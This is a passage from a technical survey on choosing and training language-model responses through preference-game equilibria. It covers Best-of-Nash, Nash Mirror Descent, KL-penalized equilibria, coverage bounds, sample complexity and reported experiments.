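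Proportional rules also limit what people can gain by misreporting their preferences, while the equilibrium can reward misreporting. Suppose that in the first group, the 15% who rank c first, b second and a third falsely report that they prefer a to b. The margin of a over b rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and the equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c change from 29%, 57% and 14% to 20%, 40% and 40%. These voters' favorite, c, becomes almost three times as likely, and their least favorite, a, becomes less likely. Brandt notes that random dictatorships are the only efficient rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Misreporting is a minor worry for a developer who pays annotators to compare anonymous responses, but a real one if the voters are organized users who want a particular answer.

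## Computing an equilibrium over sampled candidates

A sample of 64 responses has a preference matrix small enough to fill in completely, and a computer can then solve the game as precisely as needed. Hosseini and colleagues propose Best-of-Nash, which solves the game exactly, and Nash Mirror Descent, which approximates the solution through repeated small updates.

### The linear program

Best-of-Nash draws N responses y₁, …, y_N from the reference model, and the preference model estimates the win probabilities P̂(y_i ≻ y_j) with N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The weights π(y_1), …, π(y_N) then come from a linear program:

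maximize v, subject to

- Σ_j π(y_j) P̂(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every candidate y_i,
- Σ_j π(y_j) = 1, and π(y_j) ≥ 0 for every j.

The sum in the first line is the policy's win rate against y_i, so v can be no larger than the policy's worst win rate against any candidate. Maximizing v therefore finds the policy with the best worst case, which is the equilibrium. For a, b and c, the first line becomes three constraints:

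- against a: 0.5 π(a) + 0.4 π(b) + 0.9 π(c) ≥ v;
- against b: 0.6 π(a) + 0.5 π(b) + 0.3 π(c) ≥ v;
- against c: 0.1 π(a) + 0.7 π(b) + 0.5 π(c) ≥ v.

The solution is again (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), with v = 1/2 and all three constraints holding with equality. The value of a preference game is always 1/2, so v also serves as a check on the solver. If it stops early and returns weights with v = 0.49, some candidate still beats the mixture 51% of the time.

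The last step draws one response from the weights and shows it to the user.

### Nash Mirror Descent

Nash Mirror Descent uses the same candidates and the same matrix, but replaces the linear program with a simulated contest. It keeps two policies, π_t and π'_t, which both start out uniform over the candidates. In round t it computes each candidate's win rate against the current policy, r_t(y) = P̂(y ≻ π_t), and then updates both policies:

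π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(r_t(y)/β),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) exp(r_t(y)/β).

Candidates that do well against the current policy gain weight, and a larger β makes these changes smaller. After T rounds, the method returns the average of π₁, …, π_T, because the individual policies may circle around the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

In the running example, the uniform policy loses most often to c, with r₁ = (0.40, 0.53, 0.57). With β = 2, the first update gives π₂ = (0.30, 0.34, 0.36), which moves c further from its equilibrium weight of 1/7. But because a now has less weight, c's win rate drops to 0.55 and b's rises to 0.54. As c gains more weight, b's win rate overtakes c's, and b's weight starts to grow faster.

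The second update applies the same win rates again, as a guess that the next round will resemble this one. With this guess, about log N / η rounds are enough to come within η of equilibrium, instead of log N / η². Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria*, credit this result to Rakhlin and Sridharan and prove that finding an exact equilibrium from such win rates takes a number of rounds proportional to N. According to *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025), methods in which each player learns from past rounds to limit its losses can't improve on order 1/η rounds.

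Running Nash Mirror Descent with β = 2 for (2 log N + 1/2)/η rounds guarantees that, under the estimated matrix, none of the N candidates beats the average policy more than 1/2 + η of the time. For η = 0.01, this takes 270 rounds with three candidates and 882 with 64. The proof requires β to be at least 2, but the experiments used β = 1. A slightly tighter bound would extend the proof to β = 1. Hosseini and colleagues also found that β made almost no difference to the results.

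### Costs

Solving the linear program takes on the order of N^3.5 log(1/η) operations, and each round of Nash Mirror Descent takes on the order of N². With 64 candidates and η = 0.01, that is about 10 million operations for the linear program and 4 million for all 882 rounds of Nash Mirror Descent, ignoring constant factors. Hosseini and colleagues found that the measured running time of the linear program rose quickly with N, while that of Nash Mirror Descent stayed nearly flat.

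The difference hardly affects the total computation. A preference model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for every token it processes, so either method takes less arithmetic than processing one token. Filling the matrix requires 2,016 comparisons, each involving two whole responses. Both methods require the full matrix, so the only way to reduce the total computation much is to compare fewer pairs.

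### The guarantee

The equilibrium of the estimated matrix could be a poor choice for two reasons: the estimates may be wrong, and the sample may have missed a strong response. Hosseini and colleagues bound the combined effect. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error over pairs of responses from the reference model, and let C be the largest coverage of any policy, where coverage is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), the duality gap is at most

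- 3εC for Best-of-Nash, and
- 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent with β = 2 and about (2 log N + 1/2)/(εC) rounds.

This gap uses the true win probabilities and allows any response as an opponent, including those missing from the sample.

The proof takes the response y* that beats the returned policy π̂ most often. Suppose first that y* is in the sample. Its estimated win probability against π̂ is at most one half, because π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated matrix. Its true win probability can therefore exceed one half by at most the estimation error. The average error between two policies is an average over pairs of reference-model responses, with each pair weighted by the two ratios π(y)/π_ref(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most ε times the square root of the product of the two policies' coverages, and hence at most εC.

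This argument fails if y* is missing from the sample, so the proof replaces y* with a stand-in that always comes from the sample and equals y* with high probability. This changes the win probability by at most ε²C/2, so y* wins at most 1/2 + εC + ε²C/2 of the time. The gap is twice the excess over 1/2, or 2εC + ε²C, which is at most 3εC. For Nash Mirror Descent, the average policy is only an approximate equilibrium of the estimated matrix, which adds another 2εC.

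No selection method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the reference model produces K responses equally often, so that C = K. According to the preference model, y₁ beats every other response by a margin of δ, and the others all tie with one another. These estimates could arise if y₁ actually beats y₂ by 3δ (world A) or if y₂ actually beats y₁ by δ (world B). In either world, the preference model is wrong about only this pair, by 2δ, so ε = 2√2 δ/K.

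A method receives the same estimates in both worlds, so it returns y₁ with the same probability p in each. Its gap is at least 2(1 − p)δ in world A and at least 2pδ in world B. Whatever p is, one of these is at least δ, which equals εC/(2√2). Best-of-Nash always returns y₁ here, so its gap in world B is 2δ. With ten responses and ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of 0.3 and the lower bound is about 0.035. A low average error doesn't rule out a wrong winner, because a single wrong entry can change the winner while barely affecting the average.

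### When the guarantee applies

C is usually enormous. A policy's coverage, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), is largest when the policy puts all its probability on the response that the reference model is least likely to produce, so C is 1 divided by that response's probability. Llama 3 can produce more than 10^510 sequences of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability below 10^(−510), and C is above 10^510. The duality gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 3εC is uninformative for open-ended text.

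The required sample size shows the same problem. Every possible response has a probability of at least 1/C, so a sample of 4C log(2/ε) misses any particular one with a probability of at most (ε/2)⁴. The theorem therefore assumes a sample that almost certainly contains every response the model can give. With ε = 0.05, a sample of N = 64 is large enough only if C is at most 4.3, so the model can have at most four possible responses. With ε = 0.1, the limit on C is even tighter, because 3εC is below 1 only for C up to 3.3.

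The guarantee can be useful when the response set is small, such as when a model picks from a few labels or answers a multiple-choice question. Even then, one rare option can make it useless. If a model gives one of its ten possible answers only once in a thousand tries, C is 1,000.

Two weaker statements do hold for open-ended text. First, as before, if the estimates are off by at most η, the true duality gap against the sampled candidates is at most 2η. Second, we can calculate how likely one more sample is to change the result. Barring ties, a 65th response beats the equilibrium of the first 64 exactly when the equilibrium of all 65 uses it. All 65 come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have been drawn last, and the chance is the average number of responses in the equilibrium of 65, divided by 65. This is 1.5% if the equilibrium is always a single response, and 4.6% if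 it always mixes three. These percentages depend on the preference model's judgments, and they don't rule out a rare response that would win by a large margin.

### Why rewards need less coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for reward models. It measures how far the selected response's true reward falls below that of some good policy π*. The best achievable shortfall is of order ε√C, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error and C is the coverage of π* alone. Suppose 1% of the reference model's output is good, and π* returns only that 1%, in the same proportions. Then C is 100, however many bad responses the model could also produce. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the best achievable shortfall is 0.1, up to a constant factor.

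Best-of-N doesn't generally achieve this, because a sample large enough to contain a good response may also contain one that the reward model overrates. With the best N, the shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), or about 0.2 in this example, and it grows if N increases further. The method of Huang and colleagues achieves the better rate by weighting each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so one overrated response can't take all the probability.

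An equilibrium needs more coverage because it must win at least half the time against every opponent. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that covering the equilibrium policy alone isn't enough. In its example, every method has a duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of two problems, no matter how many comparisons it learns from. In a simpler example, the reference model produces u and v equally often and never produces z, and u and v tie. In one world, u beats z two-thirds of the time and z always beats v. In the other, u and v are swapped. Always returning u is an equilibrium in the first world and always returning v is one in the second, but comparisons between u and v can't distinguish the two worlds. A method that can return only u or v can therefore do no better than split evenly between them, and z beats that mixture two-thirds of the time.

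A reward model faces no such problem, because whether u is better than v doesn't depend on z.

### Experiments

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, TLDR (texts to summarize), HelpSteer2 (general requests for help) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). For each prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA3-SFT generated 64 responses, and LLaMA3-PM estimated the win probabilities. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared the selected response with a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order. If the two verdicts agreed, the result was a win or a loss, and otherwise a draw. The scores below are the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of draws.

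| Dataset | Unselected response | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

Selecting a response added about 11 percentage points on TLDR and 25 on the other two datasets. On TLDR, the score rose steadily as the sample grew from 1 to 64 and approached that of a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. The quality of the judge mattered surprisingly little. On TLDR, PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, gave similar results to LLaMA3-PM, which is 20 times larger. The model that generated the candidates mattered more. Gemma-SFT, the smallest of the three tested, did clearly worse than the other two.

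A separate test on HelpSteer2 compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary Best-of-N, using 128 candidates per prompt. The reward model and the preference model were trained from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, on the same comparisons. Against the response that people had preferred, Best-of-Nash scored 68.0%, Best-of-N scored 64.0%, and a random candidate scored 47.0%. The four-point gain over Best-of-N required 8,128 comparisons per prompt instead of 128 reward scores.

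The last test compared selection with training. Nash-MD, the training method of Munos and colleagues, raised the score of the small model Qwen3-0.6B on HelpSteer2 from 34.2% to 41.5%. Selecting from 64 of the untrained model's responses scored higher, at 50.5% with Best-of-Nash and 52.0% with Nash Mirror Descent. Training mostly turned losses into draws. It raised the win rate only from 13% to 14%, while Best-of-Nash reached 29%.

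This was one short training run on a very small model, so it doesn't show that selection is generally better than training. Selection also takes much more compute per prompt. The trained model generates one response, while Best-of-Nash generates 64 and then compares them in 2,016 pairs, using a preference model 13 times the size of the model that wrote the responses.

### How much the equilibrium adds

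Most of the improvement comes from comparing responses, not from computing the equilibrium. Selecting the response with the highest Borda score uses the same matrix without solving a game, and it achieved 91% of Best-of-Nash's gain on TLDR, 96% on HelpSteer2 and 88% on UltraFeedback. It trails Best-of-Nash by 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively. Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent are designed to find the same equilibrium, but their scores differ by up to 2.1 points, so leads of this size over Borda could easily be due to chance.

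The two rules usually return the same response, because the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of samples. If that share was similar on all three datasets, the difference came entirely from the other 26.2%, where Best-of-Nash would have led by about 4, 3 and 12 points. A larger test on only such samples would show whether the lead is real.

The scores also compare each method with one fixed answer per prompt, while the equilibrium is designed to protect against the strongest opponent. In the running example, a test against typical responses would favor c, even though b beats c 70% of the time. A fairer test of the equilibrium would measure how often each method's choice loses to the response that beats it most often.

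Best-of-Nash replaced both the reward model and the selection rule, so its four-point lead over Best-of-N could come from either change or both. The test didn't include a Borda score from the same preference model, which would have separated the two effects. The small gap between Borda and Best-of-Nash elsewhere suggests that most of the lead comes from the preference model.

Other evidence also suggests that comparing pairs is valuable in itself. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that a judge captured 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice when it scored two responses separately, and 61.2% when it compared them directly. Two candidates can't form a cycle, so every sensible pairwise rule picks the same response and the equilibrium adds nothing. In a related test with four candidates, separate scoring produced ties in 67% of pairs,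 which direct comparison can often break. The judge's instructions also matter, since Guan and Du's tournaments did better with judges that each compared one aspect of the solutions than with a general judge.

### Comparing fewer pairs

Hosseini and colleagues leave open how to choose which pairs to compare. Checking an equilibrium requires only the comparisons that involve the responses it uses, so much of the matrix is unnecessary. A mixture of s responses out of N requires s(N − s) + s(s − 1)/2 comparisons. With 64 candidates, checking a single response takes 63 of the 2,016 possible comparisons, and checking a mixture of three takes 186.

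The remaining difficulty is finding the right responses to check. One way is to build up the set gradually:

1. Start with one promising candidate, such as the winner of a knockout, and compare it with all the others.
2. Solve the game for the responses in the set, and look for a candidate outside the set that beats the resulting mixture.
3. If there is one, add the strongest such candidate, compare it with all the others, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, because the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole sample.

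In the running example, if the set starts with only c, then b is added because it beats c. The equilibrium of b and c is b alone, which a beats, so a is added too, and the next solution is the full mixture of a, b and c. With 64 candidates, each addition requires at most 62 comparisons. The procedure avoids many comparisons when the equilibrium uses few responses, although it may also add some responses that end up with no weight.

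*An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reviews theoretical results on reading as few entries as possible, but these are less useful at this scale. If a pure equilibrium exists, reading a number of entries proportional to N is enough to find it. Finding all equilibria takes on the order of N k⁵ log² N entries, where k is the number of responses they use. With N = 64 and k = 3, N k⁵ alone is 15,552, far more than the 2,016 pairs.

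Another approach is to predict the whole matrix without reading any two responses together. The preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reads each response once and converts it into a list of numbers, so 64 responses take 64 passes. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, and the log-odds that y beats y' are

y₁y'₂ − y₂y'₁.

If the second number is the same for every response, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, but in general it allows cycles. Setting a = (1, 0), b = (−0.39, 0.41) and c = (0, −2.20) reproduces the running example's 60%, 70% and 90% almost exactly. Longer lists of numbers can represent any preference matrix. The formula also guarantees that opposite entries sum to 1, so the order of the responses has no effect. But the model processes each response separately, so it may lose some of the benefit that Landesberg found in direct comparison.

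When responses have a final answer, grouping them by that answer reduces the number of candidates. *BOSS* (2026) does this and compares one representative from each group. It uses a limited number of tokens to compare answers that could still win, and returns the one with the highest estimated win rate. It doesn't compute an equilibrium, but the same grouping would reduce the computation needed to find one.

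### When each comparison is a single vote

So far, each comparison has produced a win probability. A person, or a judge that only names a winner, gives one vote, and estimating the probability takes many. (Repeating votes reduces random error, but it can't correct a judge's bias.)

The simplest approach is to collect the same number of votes on every pair. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that 8 log(2N²/δ)/η² votes per pair are enough to come within η of equilibrium with probability 1 − δ. For 64 candidates, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,600 votes per pair, or 19 million in total. It allows for noisier data than votes, so a quarter as many would be enough, but that is still nearly 5 million votes for one prompt. In the worst case, the dependence on 1/η² is unavoidable.

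Adaptive methods use fewer votes on pairs that don't matter. Dudík and colleagues use sparring, in which two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. In each round, both copies choose a response, someone votes between the two, and each copy adjusts its choices according to whether it won. According to *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023), this kind of play needs about 2N/η² votes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of votes grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, not the number of pairs.

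If the equilibrium uses only s responses, even fewer votes can be enough. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes Sparse Sparring, an algorithm that drops responses once the votes rule them out of the equilibrium. Its total shortfall over T votes is about √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the matrix. Once T is large enough to make the constant negligible, the number of votes needed is about s/η², so for a mixture of three responses it no longer depends on N. The original analysis assumes a unique equilibrium. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) obtains a closely related bound without that assumption, using a simpler algorithm.

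Jiang and Zhang instead repeatedly solve linear programs on the votes collected so far. Their method removes a response if the program's value stays nearly the same without it, then estimates the weights of those that remain. The number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/η instead of 1/η², but η here measures only the bias of the estimated weights, meaning how far their average over many runs is from an equilibrium, and the weights from a single run can be further off.

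Finding a Condorcet winner is an easier task. The method of Maiti, Boczar and colleagues needs about

log(1/δ) · Σ 1/m(y)²

votes, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where m(y) is the winner's margin over y and the sum runs over the other candidates. Small margins are expensive. Response d beats a, b and c by only 0.02 each, so the sum is 3/0.02² = 7,500.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, avoid many of these comparisons by also comparing the losing candidates with each other. A candidate that loses to anyone can't be the Condorcet winner, and showing that a loses to c, by a margin of 0.4, takes fewer comparisons than showing that it loses to d. Likewise, a eliminates b, and b eliminates c. For a fixed δ, their formula gives about 500 instead of 7,500, including the comparisons needed to find out which opponents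 are strong.

This shortcut works only if a Condorcet winner is known to exist. If d won 48% of the time against each of the others, instead of 52%, the same votes would still eliminate a, b and c, leaving only d, which loses to all three.

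## Equilibria kept close to a reference model

Most methods that train a language model toward an equilibrium solve a modified game in which each player is penalized for moving away from the reference model. This game always has exactly one equilibrium, and learning it from comparisons can take less data. The penalty also means that some responses may beat that equilibrium more than half the time.

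### The penalized game

In the version that Munos and colleagues use, the first player's payoff is

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player's payoff falls by β times its own divergence from the reference model and rises by β times the other player's divergence, so the two payoffs still sum to 1.

To find the best reply to an opponent π', we can drop the last term, which the first player can't affect. That leaves

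Σ π(y) [ P(y ≻ π') − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define the policy

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for P(y ≻ π') and substituting turns the sum into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π̂). The divergence is zero only when π = π̂, so π̂ is the only best reply, and any other policy earns less by exactly β KL(π ‖ π̂). At equilibrium, a policy is the best reply to itself:

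π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a response's probability at equilibrium differs from its probability under the reference model by a factor of at most e^(1/β). The equilibrium therefore gives some probability to all the responses that the reference model can produce, and only to those.

Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium. To see why there can't be two, suppose that π and π' both satisfy the condition. Taking logarithms gives

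log( π(y) / π'(y) ) = [ P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π') ] / β + a constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − π'(y) and sum over the responses. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π') + KL(π' ‖ π), and the right side becomes

[ P(π ≻ π) − P(π' ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π') ] / β.

The first and last terms are 1/2 each, and the middle two probabilities sum to 1, so the right side is 0. Both divergences must then be 0, so the two policies are identical.

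Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify this policy as a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced that concept in 1995 to describe players who are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. In its most common form, each player judges payoffs with the same kind of random error used to derive the Bradley-Terry formula, then picks the action that looks best. If the errors have scale β, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(payoff/β), which is the condition above with a uniform reference model. In training, developers instead set β to limit how far the model moves from the reference.

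Ordinary reward maximization with the same penalty gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that the game has the same solution if Bradley-Terry holds and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. With the win probability as the payoff, the same β keeps the policy much closer to the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, and one has a reward 5 higher than the other's, so it wins 99.3% of comparisons. At β = 1, the reward-maximizing policy produces the better response 99.3% of the time, while the equilibrium policy produces it only 62% of the time.

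### The running example with a penalty

Solving the fixed-point condition numerically for a, b and c with a uniform reference model gives these equilibria. The last column is the duality gap in the game without the penalty.

| Penalty | a | b | c | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference model) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| β = 1 | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.352 | 0.101 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.521 | 0.281 | 0.073 |
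| β = 0.01 | 0.267 | 0.579 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| None | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0 |

At β = 1, c is narrowly the most likely response, although it is the least likely without the penalty. A large β keeps the policy so close to the reference model that each response is in effect compared with responses drawn from the reference model. The responses with the highest win rates in this comparison gain the most probability. If the reference model is uniform, ranking responses by these win rates gives the Borda ranking, which c leads. Response b becomes the most likely once β falls below about 0.67.

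As β shrinks, the weight of response *a* falls and then recovers. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium still returns *c* about twice as often as it would without the penalty, and *c* beats *a* 90% of the time. At smaller β, *c* loses weight and *a* becomes useful again because it beats *b*.

### What the penalty protects

Munos and colleagues give two reasons to stay near the reference model. A preference model is more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, which often come from the reference model, and developers may already know that the reference model is safe. Ye and colleagues add that human labelers can be unrepresentative or make mistakes, so β should reflect how much the developer trusts the preferences.

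The penalty also keeps the text fluent, even if the preference model wrongly ranks a string of gibberish above every sensible answer. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000, so a string with a probability of 10^(−500) under the reference model remains practically impossible.

The penalty also makes near ties less of a problem. Without it, the equilibrium switched entirely from d to f when the estimated win probability of d over f fell from 50.1% to 49.9%. If d and f are the only candidates and the reference model produces them equally often, the log-odds of d over f in the penalized equilibrium equal d's margin divided by β. At β = 0.1, the same change in the estimate lowers the probability of d only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

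### What the penalty costs

The fixed-point condition also shows how often each response beats the penalized equilibrium. Averaging its logarithm over π and subtracting gives

P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 = β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

So the responses that still win more than half the time against π are the ones whose probability the equilibrium has raised the most. The duality gap in the original game is twice the largest value of the right side, so it is at most 2β log(1/π_ref(y)), where y is the response that does best against π. With 64 candidates equally likely under π_ref and β = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.083. For open-ended text, the bound is usually uninformative because good responses can have extremely low probability under π_ref.

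A response d might beat each of a, b and c 80% of the time but appear only once in a thousand samples from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium returns d about 2% of the time, and the gap is 0.59. At β = 0.03, it returns d about 96% of the time. The penalty that suppresses gibberish also suppresses a rare, excellent answer, because the formula depends only on a response's win rate and its reference probability.

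A weaker guarantee does survive. As Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, note, the equilibrium policy π* has a penalized payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent π. Rearranging this gives

P(π ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + β [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ].

No policy that is at least as close to the reference model as π* can beat it more than half the time.

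The penalty can easily be too strong in practice. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with IPO, which optimizes against a fixed opponent, at penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The model with the weakest penalty beat the other two in 67% and 77% of comparisons. The preference model that labeled the training data also judged these comparisons, but GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order on a separate benchmark. They tested nothing below 0.1, so the results don't show where a weaker penalty starts to do harm.

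### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The discussion so far assumes that the win probabilities are known. A developer who has only n recorded votes must first estimate a preference function and then solve the game it defines. The question is how quickly the duality gap of the penalized game, defined with J in place of P, shrinks as n grows.

Ye and colleagues gave the first such analysis with a KL penalty. Their method keeps every preference function that fits the votes reasonably well and chooses the policy with the best worst case over all these functions and all opponents. This pessimism steers the policy away from responses that the data barely cover. The policy's shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of votes and C measures how well the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium and every possible opponent, so halving this bound takes four times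 as many votes.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, improve the rate to 1/n with a simpler method. It fits the preference function by least squares and computes the penalized equilibrium as if the estimates were correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap is at most of order

(1/β + 1/β³) · C log(M/δ) / n,

where M is the number of preference functions under consideration and C is again a coverage constant. One of the M functions must be the true one.

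The rate improves because small errors matter less in the penalized game. Let e be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against the true equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that using estimated win rates moves the equilibrium by at most a constant times e/β. Errors in comparisons between two other policies cancel, because overestimating one side's win probability means underestimating the other's. A policy's loss relative to the best reply is β times a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance near its minimum. This loss is therefore at most proportional to e², and the squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks like 1/n.

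For example, suppose two responses are equally likely, the true margin between them is 0.01, and the estimate is −0.01. Without a penalty, the policy picks the wrong response and has a gap of 0.02. At β = 0.1, its gap in the penalized game is 0.001. Halving both the margin and the estimate halves the first gap to 0.01 and cuts the second to a quarter, 0.00025.

However, the factor 1/β³ is large when the penalty is weak. Ignoring coverage and constants, the new bound beats 1/√n only above about a million votes at β = 0.1 and about a trillion at β = 0.01. The faster rate is useful to a developer who wants a fixed penalty for its own sake, but it doesn't help one who wants the original equilibrium. Reducing the original gap to ε requires a β roughly proportional to ε, and the new bound then requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ votes, compared with 1/ε² for the method of Ye and colleagues.

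Coverage is a bigger obstacle, because data on the equilibrium's own responses are again not enough. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide the necessary coverage for long responses. They considered using Gemma-7B-it as a source of training data for Gemma-2B-it, a smaller model from the same family, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the two. With models that far apart, C could be so large that neither bound is informative.

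Other games with a KL penalty have the same 1/n rate. Horwitz and colleagues prove this rate for players who also care about the variability of their results, and *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) extends it to certain games that are not constant-sum.

### Penalties other than KL

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error arises with any strongly convex penalty, not only the KL divergence. A strongly convex penalty is one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola.

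Their preference model describes each response by a list of d numbers, φ(y), and sets

P(y ≻ y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') ),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. With two numbers per response, this is the formula y₁y'₂ − y₂y'₁ that reproduced the cycle of a, b and c.

Here the learner collects votes as it goes. In each of T rounds, it chooses two policies, draws a response from each and receives one vote. Regret is the sum, over all rounds, of how far the first policy falls short of equilibrium. In the simplest algorithm, the first policy is the equilibrium of the current estimate, and the second is a fixed exploration policy. Ignoring constants, its regret is at most the smaller of

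(d⁴ / βλ) (log T)² and (d² / √λ) √T log T,

where λ measures how much the exploration policy's responses vary in the direction of feature space where they vary least. The first bound means that the average shortfall per round falls almost as fast as 1/T.

Both bounds depend heavily on d. The feature lists have length at most 1, so λ can't exceed 1/d. With 100 features, even ignoring logarithms, neither bound is informative until T reaches about 10 billion. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows like √T instead of (log T)², but if Θ has a low rank, its bound has no explicit factor of d and becomes informative at about 100 million rounds in the same example.

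Lee and colleagues assume varied responses to avoid a large factor in the regret bound. They report that a 2025 analysis by Wu and colleagues achieves regret of order (log T)² without this assumption, but with a factor of e^(9/β), which is about 10^39 at β = 0.1.

### Finding responses that the model rarely produces

The exponential factor reflects a real difficulty. A weak penalty lets the equilibrium rely on responses that the reference model almost never produces, and a learner that samples only from its current policy may never see them. Nan and colleagues prove this for INPO, a training method that repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, gets votes on them and updates the policy. They construct a problem where INPO's duality gap stays above a constant until the number of samples is of order e^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, INPO fails on this problem with at least 90% probability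 if it uses fewer than about 1.8 billion samples. At β = 0.1, the bound is uninformative because e^2.5 is only about 12.

The remedy is to choose informative opponents. Ye and colleagues had already proposed pairing the current equilibrium with an "enhancer", a second policy chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible given the votes so far. Their method reaches a shortfall of ε with a number of votes proportional to 1/ε² and no exponential factor. But it must fit a preference model and solve a game exactly in every round, which is impractical for a language model.

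Nan and colleagues avoid both steps with ENPO. Its explorer policy samples responses on which the current policy and some alternative could still disagree strongly, relative to how tightly past data constrain them. A separate term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Over T rounds, the regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and depends only polynomially on 1/β. However, round t uses about t³ votes, so T rounds use about T⁴/4. The guaranteed average gap therefore shrinks only as the inverse eighth root of the number of votes. A variant that solves a game in every round has regret of order log(T)/β.

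In their experiments, Nan and colleagues replaced the explorer with an approximation that takes less compute and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. On AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o-mini, the original model had a length-controlled win rate of 34.8%. At INPO's default settings, INPO reached 53.7% and the new method 52.0%. With update steps eight times as large and a quarter of the penalty, INPO fell to 30.2%, while the new method rose to 58.3%. This gain may not come from exploration, because the step size and the penalty changed together and the new method also has the term that stabilizes its updates. The training votes came from a reward model, which can't represent a preference cycle, so the comparison doesn't test the case in which finding an equilibrium differs most from maximizing a reward.

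## Self-play: which methods converge, and how fast

A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program to find the equilibrium, so training has to approach it in small steps. In self-play, each step compares the model's responses with one another and makes the winners more likely. In the simplest version, the average of the policies from all steps approaches the equilibrium, but the final policy may be far from it.

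### One policy is enough

A standard way to solve a two-player game is to run two learning algorithms against each other. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy and colleagues prove that a preference game needs only one. If both players start from the same policy and use the same algorithm, they get the same win rates in the first round because the game is symmetric, so they make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical in every later round, and there is no need to run the second player separately.

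The algorithm has to have vanishing regret. Regret is the difference between the total payoff of the best single response in hindsight and the total payoff of the policies actually played, π₁ to π_T. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so

Regret = max over y of Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2,

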